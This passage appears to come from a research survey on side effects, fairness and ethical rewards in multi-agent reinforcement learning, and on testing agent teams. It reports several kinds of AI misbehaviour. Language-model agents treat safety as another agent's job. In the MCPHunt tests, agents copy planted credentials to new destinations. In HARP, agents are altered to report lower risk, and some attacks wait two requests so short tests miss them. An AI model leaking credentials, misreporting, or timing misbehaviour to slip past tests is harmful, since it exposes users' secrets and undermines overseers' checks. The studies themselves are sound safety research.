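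This failure differs from the one in the corridor, where neither robot has any information about the people. It also casts some doubt on sharing responsibility among agents. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. Appointing one of them as safety lead, with permission to change any file, helped more, and combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably. Unlike a warehouse robot, which acts on its share of a penalty automatically, a language model can treat a problem as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

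### Robots with different owners

A safety lead, a central monitor and an agreed interaction graph all require someone with authority over the whole team. *Worse Together* (2026) examines agents that work for different users and share resources such as computing clusters. It notes that such agents may have competing goals and that systems that arise on their own may lack a team lead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and the system's intended behavior. RECON and coordinated Q-learning cover only agents with a common goal. An owner who cares only about deliveries would have no reason to install RECON's penalty.

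If the owner of the building can charge for harm, how the charge is divided can determine whether the harm occurs. Suppose the two robots belong to different companies, and each detour costs 4 instead of 1. Having one robot leave the corridor still raises the total from 14 to 16. If the harm is split equally, a robot earns 10 − 3 = 7 in the blocked corridor and only 6 on the detour, so both stay. Difference rewards charge each company 6, so a robot earns 4 in the blocked corridor and 6 on the detour, and one of them leaves. If both stayed, the companies would pay 12 in total for a harm of 6, because each would be charged for the full harm its robot could have prevented by leaving.

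The result reverses when the cost is flat. Three companies each have a robot with a large shelf in the corridor. Any two robots block it at a cost of 6, a third adds nothing, and a detour again costs 1. The best arrangement keeps one robot inside. Under difference rewards, no company is charged, because no robot can unblock the corridor by leaving alone, so all three stay. The Shapley value charges each company 2, so a robot earns 8 by staying and 9 by leaving, and one leaves. The remaining two companies are then charged 3 each, so a second robot leaves as well.

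## Specifying fairness and ethical norms

Every rule for dividing a joint penalty reflects a view of what is fair. Fairness is also a question for rewards, because a policy can earn a high total while giving nearly all of it to a few agents. Researchers have proposed several measures of fairness, and the best policy can depend on which measure is used.

### Four agents and four answers

Suppose four agents gather goods, and two of them move slowly because of an impairment. Slowness is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a characteristic that should not affect an agent's expected return. The table gives the agents' expected returns under four invented policies.

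| Policy | Slow agents | Fast agents | Total | Lowest return | Generalised Gini | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 2 | 14, 16 | 34 | 2 | 5.8 | 13 |
| X | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 18 | 4 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Y | 3, 8 | 9, 10 | 30 | 3 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Z | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | 20 | 1 | 3.4 | 0 |

Standard training on the total would choose W. Max-min welfare, which no single Markov reward can express, depends only on the lowest return, so it favors X. Under X, the worst-off agent gets 1 more than under Y, while the other three together get 13 less.

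The generalised Gini welfare function is a compromise between the total and max-min. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights, and adds the results. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Y scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4, the best of the four. Moving 1 from the agent with 10 to the agent with 3 would raise Y's score to 6.7. If the weights are nearly equal, the function ranks policies much as the total does, and if almost all the weight is on the lowest return, it approaches max-min. Because the largest weight goes to whichever agent is worst off, no fixed weighted sum gives the same ranking unless the agents' returns are always in the same order.

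Parity compares groups, so the gap in the table is the difference between the average returns of slow and fast agents. Z is perfect by this measure even though one agent in each group gets almost nothing, and a policy that gave every agent zero would also be perfect.

All these figures are expected returns, which can hide unequal outcomes. If a coin toss decides which of two agents gets 10 and which gets nothing, each has an expected return of 5. With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off agent and 0.2 for the other, the Gini score of these expected returns is 5, but either result of the toss scores only 2. A designer has to decide whether fairness requires equal outcomes or only an equal chance.

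### Training agents to be fair

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a parity penalty to PPO, the algorithm that served as the comparison in the SafeLife tests. Their version, Fair-PPO, pairs each agent that has the sensitive attribute with each agent that lacks it. The penalty is

λ × (α × differences in reward so far + β × differences in predicted future reward)

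where each part adds up the differences over all pairs. The differences are absolute, so they cannot cancel out. Under policy Z the gap between the groups is 0, but the four pairs differ by 0, 8, 8 and 0, for a sum of 16.

The test was a simulated harvest game in which one team prefers red berries and the other blue. Agents plant and ripen their favourite colour and can obstruct their opponents. Half of each team can move only every second turn. La Malfa and colleagues tried values of α and β from 0 to 1, trained each policy for 1,000 games of 3,000 steps, and tested it on 1,000 new games.

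The best settings reduced the disparity between slow and fast agents by 50% to 60%, but all agents earned far less. Under the fairest policy by this measure, fast agents lost 56% of what they earned with ordinary PPO, and slow agents lost 53%. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a comparable sacrifice by both groups. These losses may explain most of the improvement, because they define disparity as a difference in rewards, which shrinks when all rewards shrink. Suppose fast agents had earned 100 and slow agents 60. After these losses they would earn 44 and about 28, so the gap would fall by 60%, but slow agents would earn only 64% as much as fast ones, up from 60%. The original policy would score higher under both max-min and the Gini function.

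La Malfa and colleagues also compared games in which every agent was fast with the same games in which every agent was slow. Fair-PPO improved on PPO in this comparison only when α and β were both high. The fairest setting reduced slow agents' reward by 42% and fast agents' reward by 38%. The fairer policies here relied heavily on moving around and obstructing other players.

A fixed penalty also determines in advance how much weight fairness gets. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains one neural network that takes the Gini weights as an input, so users can choose among many fair policies after training. The network predicts a separate return for each objective, and the agent selects actions with a high Gini score. One version also keeps a record of the rewards so far, and another adds random choice. A single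 agent takes all the actions, and its objectives represent the people or groups it should treat fairly.

They tested these methods on managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three resources on a small grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. They ran each method five times, and theirs had the highest Gini scores in all three tasks. They also measured how much of the range of possible trade-offs each set of policies covered. The version with memory and random choice covered 39% more than the best earlier method in the gathering task, but less than 1% more in advertising, where the variation between runs was far larger than that difference.

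Siddique and colleagues claim that some policy with the best Gini score always ranks first under some weighted sum of the objectives. This is true if policies can randomise, but not if they are deterministic. In an earlier example, policies A, B and C gave two agents (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, C scores 5 and A and B each score 2.8, yet no weighted sum ranks C first. They acknowledge as a limitation that linear weights may miss such policies.

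Both approaches need a fairness goal before training starts. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a policy that has already learned to maximise the total. A second network learns to predict a fairness score for each action, which is how much the action would improve the Gini score given what each objective has received so far. It trains on recordings of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. At run time, the method multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its fairness score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original policy picks two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their fairness scores are −1 and +1, the new probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.65.

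In the otter and abalone task, the adjusted policies led to more balanced populations than policies trained on the Gini function from the start. Results were much weaker in a task with four crops, shown here for PPO.

| Policy | Total reward | Best-off crop | Worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted at run time | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 203 | 52 |

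The adjustment raised the combined reward from the two middle crops from almost nothing to about 81, but barely helped the worst-off crop. One likely reason is that multiplying a near-zero probability leaves it near zero, so the method can't easily bring out behaviour that the original policy never learned. Training on the Gini function was also unreliable, since it helped the worst-off crop with PPO but not with the other two learning algorithms.

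Siddique and colleagues want to maximise the Gini score of the average returns, but their method's second network learns from the scores of individual runs, which can differ. In the coin-toss example, the score of the average returns is 5, while the individual runs score 2.

### Fairness over time

Suppose two robots share a charger that only one can use each day. As with using the corridor on alternate days, they can take turns only if the state records who went last. Without that record, a daily coin toss gives both an equal chance, but the probability that each has had five turns after ten days is only about one in four. The average gap between their totals is about 2.5 turns after ten days and 8 after a hundred. If they use the record to alternate, the gap never exceeds 1. But if one robot is away for a week, a record of who went last doesn't show how many turns it missed, so the program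 needs a running count of each robot's turns.

Memory can also reverse which action is fair. In an example from the Pareto-optimal paper by Siddique and colleagues, two users have received 10 and 0, and the agent can now give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The even split seems fairer if only the future counts, but (0, 10) is fairer when the past counts too, because it brings the totals to (10, 10) instead of (15, 5).

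*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether a plan counts as fair also depends on when its fairness is checked. Suppose two countries each need 40,000 vaccine doses. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends both countries 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans are fair in the long term because the final totals are equal, but after two months the first plan has left B with nothing. The paper therefore distinguishes long-term fairness from periodic fairness, which applies at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, which applies at every step. Designers also have to decide whether a later advantage can make up for an earlier disadvantage. If it can, country B might deserve more than half of the later doses.

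Adding memory to the state turns many of these problems into ordinary reinforcement learning. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory is enough to track how well each person is doing if and only if the measure takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can keep it up to date. A record of who went last meets these conditions, but a count that can grow forever does not, although this hardly matters if the process stops after a known number of steps.

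*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving events less weight as they age, so that the memory stays bounded however long the process runs. If the count shrinks by 10% a day before the program adds today's turn, it can never exceed 10. The drawback is that old unfairness largely stops counting. A turn from fifty days ago would count for about half a percent of a turn today.

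A learner with a memory needs experience with many possible histories, which takes time. FairQCM, an algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues, reduces this time by reusing each experience. If a server gives a customer a doughnut when the past counts are 3 and 1, the algorithm can calculate what the reward would have been with counts of 4 and 2, because it has the rule for updating the memory. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the basic version converges to the best policy under standard conditions.

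In the main test of FairQCM, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time. The server's reward gives each extra doughnut more value when it goes to someone who has had few, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer is wasted. A second test simulates a bank lending to two groups with starting credit scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The bank's reward falls as the difference in the number of loans each group receives grows, and the bank must also make a 10% profit. FairQCM reached fairer results than learners with other kinds of memory in both tests, and every lending policy met the profit target. The simulated bank has only four applicants, so the test is better evidence for the learning method than for any conclusion about real lending.

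### Giving ethics enough weight

Designers who add a reward for ethical behaviour must decide how much weight to give it relative to the agent's own objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose this weight with a method called ethical embedding, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes. They start with separate rewards for the agent's objective and for ethics, and call a policy ethical-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected ethical return. They then add the two rewards, with a weight w on the ethical one. To interfere with learning as little as possible, the algorithm finds the smallest w for which every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also ethical-optimal.

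The purchasing agent in the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues could buy from an illegal supplier at $2,800 or a legal one at $5,200. If the ethical reward is −1 for breaking the law and 0 otherwise, its weight w must exceed the saving of 2,400 for the agent to prefer the legal supplier. With w = 2,401, the illegal purchase counts as costing 5,201, which is 1 more than the legal one.

This is consistent with the limits on weighted sums, because the weight only has to produce the right optimum in one known environment. If the only legal supplier a partly trained agent has found charges $8,000, breaking the law still earns a higher combined reward. The smallest sufficient weight also leaves very little room for error in the agent's estimates. The weight has to change with the environment too. An illegal supplier at $1,000 would raise the minimum weight to 4,200, and a minor violation with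 an ethical reward of −0.1 that saved $1,000 would raise it to 10,000.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which an agent has several values in a strict order. The agent maximises the highest value first and then the next, and its own achievement is never the highest.

According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the method is also meant for multi-agent systems. However, a guarantee about one learner's optimal policies does not automatically extend to every equilibrium among several learners. In the corridor example, suppose each robot loses w when both are inside. Any w above 1 creates two good equilibria, each with exactly one robot in the corridor. In a third equilibrium, each robot enters with probability 1/w. With w = 1.01, the robots in this third equilibrium block the corridor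 on 98% of days. With w = 10, they block it on only 1%, so a designer may want a weight far above the minimum.

### Agents with different morals

An ethical reward can also take many forms. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave learning agents different moral rewards and had them play repeated games in pairs. They distinguished between rewards based on consequences and rewards based on norms, and between morality that comes from society's norms and morality that comes from an agent's own virtues. Some agents had a single virtue and others had a mixture.

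A simple prisoner's dilemma shows why the choice matters. Two players get 3 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The table lists what an agent would prefer under four simplified moral rewards.

| The agent's reward | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | Cooperate |
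| A bonus for cooperating | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A penalty for unequal payoffs | Cooperate | Defect |
| A penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated last time | Cooperate after cooperation | No preference after defection |

The four ethical-sounding rewards lead to different outcomes. Two agents rewarded only for equality get the same reward whether their payoffs are 2 each or 3 each, so they may never start cooperating. An agent rewarded for the sum of the payoffs will keep cooperating with a selfish partner, getting 1 while the partner gets 4. The cooperative agents that Piche and colleagues trained had the same weakness.

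The effect of a moral reward also depends on the game. Tennant and colleagues used two others besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. An agent that values the sum of payoffs may accept that risk, which helps a pair cooperate. In the volunteer's dilemma, both players benefit if either one makes a sacrifice. When one volunteer is enough, two agents that value the sum still have to settle who volunteers, which is the same problem as in the corridor.

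Tennant and colleagues examined how differences in agents' morals affect cooperation, defection and exploitation. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, they study populations of such agents rather than pairs.

### Rules, rewards and character

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that specifying ethics through rules or a single reward leaves out character. They say rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations and do not create lasting habits. They also say a single reward compresses several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to game the score. They propose treating virtues such as honesty as stable dispositions of a policy, which should persist when the agent's incentives, partners or surroundings change.

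The proposal has an agent learn from imperfect examples of good behaviour, keep separate rewards for separate values, and stay close to a template of virtuous behaviour. It also draws on ethical traditions that machine ethics has mostly neglected. The Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, for example, might lead an agent to favour low-impact, reversible actions. In the proposed system, a program first blocks actions that break firm safety rules. A router then chooses between a policy built around virtues and one that seeks the best outcomes. To test whether a disposition lasts, researchers would change the agent's partners or reverse its incentives.

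Results from language models give some reason to run such tests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that every model tested cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared fund. Part of the difference might come from scoring, because the public goods game gives credit for partial contributions. Even so, a model's cooperation in one game is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

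The method for keeping an agent close to a virtuous template comes from earlier work on affinity-based reinforcement learning. It penalizes the agent by λ times the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's. In a simulation inspired by the border-control game *Papers, Please*, agents chose the honest action more often as λ increased.

But this penalty does not guarantee the stability that Ghasemi and Crowley want. Suppose the template is honest 90% of the time, and dishonesty earns the agent an extra reward of g. With two possible actions, the agent's best probability of honesty is 0.9 − g/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. At λ = 5, an agent that can gain 1 is honest 80% of the time, while one that can gain 10 is never honest. An agent whose training had stopped would keep its disposition when incentives changed, but one that kept learning would lose it. A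 very large λ prevents this, but it also makes the agent copy the template even where the template does the task badly.

Defenders of rules can also point out that the proposed system depends on them, since its first component blocks forbidden actions. Ghasemi and Crowley accept that safety needs firm constraints, so they object only to using rules alone. They also question whether their own approach would end up putting all the ethical guidance into a single reward. The template penalty need not be part of that reward, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as the actions taken. But the method still combines reward and virtue into one score, and someone has to choose λ. The proposal can be tested, but it is a short workshop paper without experiments, so it offers no evidence yet that virtuous agents would behave better.

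### Whose norms?

With all of these methods, people still have to choose which norms an agent should follow. Alamdari and colleagues would rely on a trained domain expert, acting in good faith, to choose fairness criteria that suit the problem. An expert can foresee consequences that others would miss, such as the effect of a loan default on someone's credit score. But expertise in lending does not give anyone special authority to decide what a bank owes its customers. Tennant and colleagues warn that imposing any one type of morality from the top down is extremely difficult and can be risky, and they favour studying how moral behaviour develops through learning. A supporter of relying on experts could reply that someone still has to choose the norms when writing the moral rewards from which the agents learn.

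Designers can also infer norms from what people do. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* describes a method that infers a reward from demonstrations of desired behaviour and then trains an agent on it. The designer doesn't have to write the norms down but still has to pick the demonstrators, and the agent may copy their faults. Ghasemi and Crowley accept imperfect examples because they expect agents to refine the learned norms through interaction. That reply is incomplete without a standard for telling whether a change is an improvement.

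Ranking norms in a strict order settles conflicts between them, but it also means that the smallest gain in a higher value outweighs any loss in a lower one, as happens when safety is ranked first. One can defend this for a few values, such as not injuring people, but the defense is less convincing for a long list whose order reasonable people would disagree about.

Weights allow compromise, but Ghasemi and Crowley object that moral objectives typically have no common scale. Suppose one policy scores 3 for honesty and 1 for kindness, and another scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, the first has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the designer measures kindness in units a tenth the size, the second has the higher total, 21 to 13, although neither policy has changed. The best reply is that any agent that acts makes some trade-off, and writing down the weights at least lets other people see the trade-off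 and object to it.

A designer could avoid choosing by offering a set of fair policies, as Siddique and colleagues do, and letting users pick. This works well when the users are the people the policy affects, which is not true of the warehouse manager. Ghasemi and Crowley point out that a set of efficient policies does not determine which one to deploy, although it narrows the choice.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes an approach by Chaput in which judging programs assess each action by weighing formal arguments based on moral values. A related system gives users some say by adapting to their values, but it does not change the underlying ethical framework that its designers chose.

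Ghasemi and Crowley add that ideas such as justice, dignity and public benefit differ between communities, and they ask researchers to state the values built into their tests instead of assuming that everyone agrees. If two communities' robots share a road, stating the values would let either community object to the rule about who gives way before the robots start following it. It would not resolve a conflict between the communities, because the robots would still need a single rule.

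## Finding out which side effects matter

Even when people agree on the norms an agent should follow, someone has to find out which of its effects break them. A constrained MDP needs a cost function, a shield needs a rule, and RECON's monitor needs a complete penalty function. Often, the information needed to specify these is discovered only after a product is in use. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product had reached Asia. Agents can get some of this information earlier, for example from the reward they already have.

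### The written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and never considers lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may later drive through lava. Inverse reward design treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. Listeners make a similar inference when they take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

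The method describes a reward by its weights on features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment. If her true weights are w, the method assumes that she writes w̃ with a probability proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where a higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives

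P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the reward, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every reward Alice could have written.

Suppose she could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across. If she wants to protect the grass, going around is worth 1 to her and crossing is worth 0. If she cares only about speed, these values are reversed. With β = 2, she would write the "around" reward with a probability of about 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. If the robot initially considers both cases equally likely, seeing the "around" reward raises its probability that she wants to protect the grass to about 0.88. On a map without lava, her choice of reward can't affect whether the robot crosses lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

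Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. If lava is equally likely to have a weight of −10 or +10, its average weight is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward.

Like an impact measure, this kind of planning needs a baseline. If the starting state is always assigned a reward of 0, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average feature counts from training are assigned a reward of 0 instead, the robot tries to stay close to what it would have encountered there. The training baseline worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

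The experiments measured how often the robot entered lava on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the squares. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava, whereas a robot that took the reward literally often drove in. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers per square and had no lava detector. The method still worked well if Alice had fitted her reward directly to those numbers. Both robots did worse if she had first trained a program to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. That program could mistake lava for a target, which misled the robot that took the reward literally. Inference was harder for inverse reward design because it had to find weights on the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classified squares.

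Inverse reward design assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which limits it to small environments. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. If the warehouse manager tested the robots one at a time, inverse reward design would leave the weight on "two large shelves in the corridor" uncertain, so cautious robots would avoid blocking the corridor. But every other situation with two robots would be unfamiliar too, so they would also avoid harmless ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

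### Asking which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out which questions an agent should ask its user about side effects. They divide the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know if it may change. The agent leaves the unknown features alone until the user gives permission to change them. It can ask the user once, about at most k features.

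Suppose a robot has to reach a switch and has no information about a carpet, a door or a box. The values here are invented.

| Route | Features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | Carpet | 10 |
| Through the door, moving the box | Door, box | 8 |
| Through the door, around the box | Door | 5 |
| The long way round | None | 2 |

The robot may ask about two features. For each pair it could ask about, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking about a different pair. The loss depends on what the user would allow.

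| Question | Worst case | Value after this question | Value after the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User allows the door and box but not the carpet | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | User allows the door and box but not the carpet | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Door and box | User allows only the carpet | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and the door. If the user refuses both, it takes the long way round.

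To save time, the algorithm first discards features that no best route would change, whatever the user allowed. In Zhang and colleagues' example grid, this removes a box and a door from consideration. They prove that this step never discards a feature that matters.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. If users allow dirty carpets 1% of the time, and independently allow opening the door and moving the box 90% of the time each, asking about the door and box leads to an average value of about 7.1, compared with 4.8 for asking about the carpet and door. The rule suits a robot that has no idea what its user would say, but one with experience of similar users could do better.

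The method also assumes that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the others. This assumption fails in the corridor, where the manager would allow either robot A or robot B to enter, but not both. The agent has to ask instead about a feature such as "people can get through", which someone must first put in the model. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to minimize the number of side effects the agent asks about before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

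### Comparing kinds of feedback

Users can also judge what an agent does. In the box-pushing and driving simulations described earlier, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback, using an oracle in place of a human user. The table gives the results on maps where the agent could avoid the side effects.

| Feedback | What it requires | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random actions | A number for the harm each action does | None from the choice of actions | Much less harm after 500 answers |
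| Strict approval of random actions | A yes or no for each action, with no for any harm | Mild and severe harm look the same | Much less harm after 500 answers |
| Lenient approval of random actions | A yes or no, with no only for severe harm | Mild harm goes unreported | Some mild harm remained |
| Corrections | Constant supervision of the agent | Covers only the agent's usual route, and counts every action except the correction as harmful | Needed the fewest samples |
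| Demonstrations | A few complete runs by a person | Says nothing about places the person didn't visit, and counts any difference from the person's choices as harmful | Better than no feedback, but more runs did not always help |
| Exploration | A simulator with penalties, or real mistakes | Covers mainly the area around the usual route | Effective after a reasonable number of runs |

The kinds of feedback that worked well were hard to provide. People rarely know the exact penalty for an action, and they may struggle to approve or reject a single action without seeing the rest of the trip. Corrections are easier to give, but someone has to watch the robot all the time. Demonstrations don't need this supervision, but they were the least reliable. They also fail if the person's way of doing the task exceeds the agent's slack.

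Exploration covered only a small part of the map, but this hardly mattered, probably because the places the agent needed for its task were near its usual route. Limited exploration may matter more for teams, since feedback on the robots' usual behaviour gave unstable results in the tests of coordinated Q-learning.

No kind of feedback could make up for a missing feature. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the box-pushing agent's state, the agent got contradictory feedback because it could not tell when it was pushing the box on a rug, which was harmful, and when it was pushing it elsewhere, which was harmless. Their survey adds that feedback in real use may arrive late, which makes it harder for an agent to connect the feedback with the action that caused it.

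### Written instructions

Designers of language-model agents can describe unwanted effects in words. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with one side effect, the spread of passwords and other credentials. The agents used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a language model to tools such as files, databases and web browsers. Their tasks gave them no reason to break a rule, unlike the benchmarks that pressure agents to reach a target. A typical task was to copy a software project to a new folder or write a report about it.

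MCPHunt planted fake credentials in the files and checked whether the agent later wrote them somewhere else. Reading and writing were each harmless alone, since the agent needed permission both to read the files and to write its results. The harm came from combining the two, much as it does with the robots in the corridor, although MCPHunt tests one agent with several tools.

They then tried three levels of instruction. The first was a brief reminder about privacy, the second gave explicit rules for each kind of destination, and the third added detailed guidance with examples of safe reports. The table shows how often credentials spread, as a percentage of the risk tasks in one test environment.

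| Model | No instruction | General reminder | Explicit rules | Detailed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2 | 47.2 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9 | 48.1 | 30.6 | 26.9 |

Detailed instructions nearly solved the problem for GPT-5.4 but only halved it for MiniMax-M2.7. The general reminder barely helped any model. This is discouraging, because the reminder is the only one of the three that a designer could write without first working out where credentials might end up.

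These figures include tasks that required the agent to copy everything, which meant copying the credentials too. In the remaining tasks, across all three test environments, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 13.9% with no instruction to 0.3% with detailed examples. It completed about 80% of tasks at every level of instruction, so the rules did not make it noticeably less useful.

How often credentials spread also depended on the route the data took. In the main test, GPT-5.4 spread credentials in 74% of tasks that involved copying information from a web page to a local file or database, and in none of the tasks where it worked near credentials but did not need them. Li and colleagues tried a guard, similar to a shield, that removed credentials when the agent tried to write them. In web-page tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guard reduced the rate of spreading from 79.5% to 51.3%. The trial was small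 (39 pairs of runs), but it suggests that even a program built to catch one known kind of harm can miss much of it.

### Alone and together

Instructions can prevent a joint side effect only after someone has noticed it. A direct way to look for one is to run each agent alone, run the agents together on the same work, and compare the harm. For two agents, the harm due to their interaction is

H(A and B) − H(A) − H(B) + H(neither)

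where H is the measured harm and H(neither) allows for harm that would have happened anyway. In the corridor this gives 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. If each robot alone did 2 units of damage to the floor and the pair did 4, the interaction would be 0, and fixing each robot separately would be enough.

The comparison between German petrol markets with one pricing program and those with two was an unplanned version of this test. The result also depends on whether the agents are still learning, because a test with fixed policies measures only how their present behaviour combines. If the pricing programs in the earlier simulations had trained separately and then met for a short test, they might not have had time to learn to punish price cuts.

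Testing pairs is not enough either. If blocking a wider corridor takes three large shelves, every pair of robots will pass the test. Ten robots form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, so testing every group soon becomes impractical as robots are added.

Joint harm can also be rare even when the actions behind it are common. If two robots each independently spend 1% of their time in the corridor, both are there only 0.01% of the time. Ordinary testing could easily miss those moments, so it helps to search for bad cases deliberately.

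Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, do this for unfairness. Their program, published in September 2026, searches for runs in which a trained team divides its rewards unevenly. It uses Jain's index, which for N agents with rewards x₁ to x_N is

(x₁ + … + x_N)² ÷ (N × (x₁² + … + x_N²))

The index is 1 if all agents get the same amount and 1/N if one agent gets everything. Policy Z from the previous section, which gave returns of 1 and 9 within each group, had no gap between the groups but scores only 0.61 on this index. FairTest takes runs that look unfair or in which the agents were nearly undecided between actions, varies them, and keeps the most promising ones for the next round.

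In three small simulated games, FairTest found 43% to 412% more unfair runs than the best of four other testing methods. The comparison may not be quite even. Wang and Xie give every method a budget of 18,000 runs, but FairTest reported more than 19,000 failures in one game, so the budget apparently doesn't count every run it used. The number of failures also doesn't show how often unfairness occurs in normal use, because FairTest searches for failures on purpose. A similar search could still look for blocked corridors if a program could measure when people are stuck.

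In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (May 2026) studied how far one agent's mistake spreads in a simulated financial service run by seven language-model agents. They ran each request twice, once normally and once after interfering with part of the system, for example by making one agent report a lower risk. They then compared the total change across all the agents with the change in the affected agent's output. With one altered agent and no defences, the total was on average about 3.9 times the change at that agent.

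The ratio measures changes in the agents' output, not harm to customers. It can also be high just because the original change was small. Language models may give different answers to the same request, so comparing two normal runs would help show how much of the total is ordinary variation.

HARP measures how a fault travels through a team. All its agents are present in both runs, so it does not replace the comparison of agents alone and together. In the corridor neither robot has a fault, so HARP would have nothing to alter.

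### What such tests miss

All of these tests depend on a measure that someone has chosen. If the warehouse manager records only deliveries and collisions, running the robots together will show no problem, because neither measure includes the people stuck outside the corridor. Jain's index doesn't measure the overall size of the rewards, so a team whose members all lose half their reward gets the same score as before. MCPHunt detects only exact copies of a credential or of a long part of one. When Li and colleagues had a language model review 150 runs that their detector had passed, the model flagged 8% for some kind of disclosure, though none contained a complete credential.

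A general impact measure may catch some side effects that nobody listed, and people outside the test can report others. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of side effects to gather such reports, which helps designers test for problems that have already happened elsewhere.

Tests can also miss harm that starts after they end. In one of HARP's attacks, the altered agents behave normally for two requests before interfering, so a test with only one or two requests would find nothing. A ten-period test of the simulated investment agents described earlier would have found no violations either. Longer tests help, but they can still miss rare incidents. If an incident is equally likely every day, 100 days without one rule out only rates above about 3% a day, at 95% confidence. Those 100 days are even weaker evidence if harm builds up slowly, such as wear that eventually makes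 a floor unsafe.

Results for one population of agents may not apply to another. For example, testing the cooperative Trust-and-Split agents only with copies of themselves would not have revealed their weakness against a selfish partner. In MCPHunt's main test, the rate at which agents spread credentials unnecessarily ranged from 11.5% to 41.3% across five models, so replacing the model can change the result even when the tools and tasks stay the same. A warehouse may also buy new robots or retrain old ones. With ten robots, replacing one changes 511 of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so about half of the earlier results would no longer describe the robots in use.
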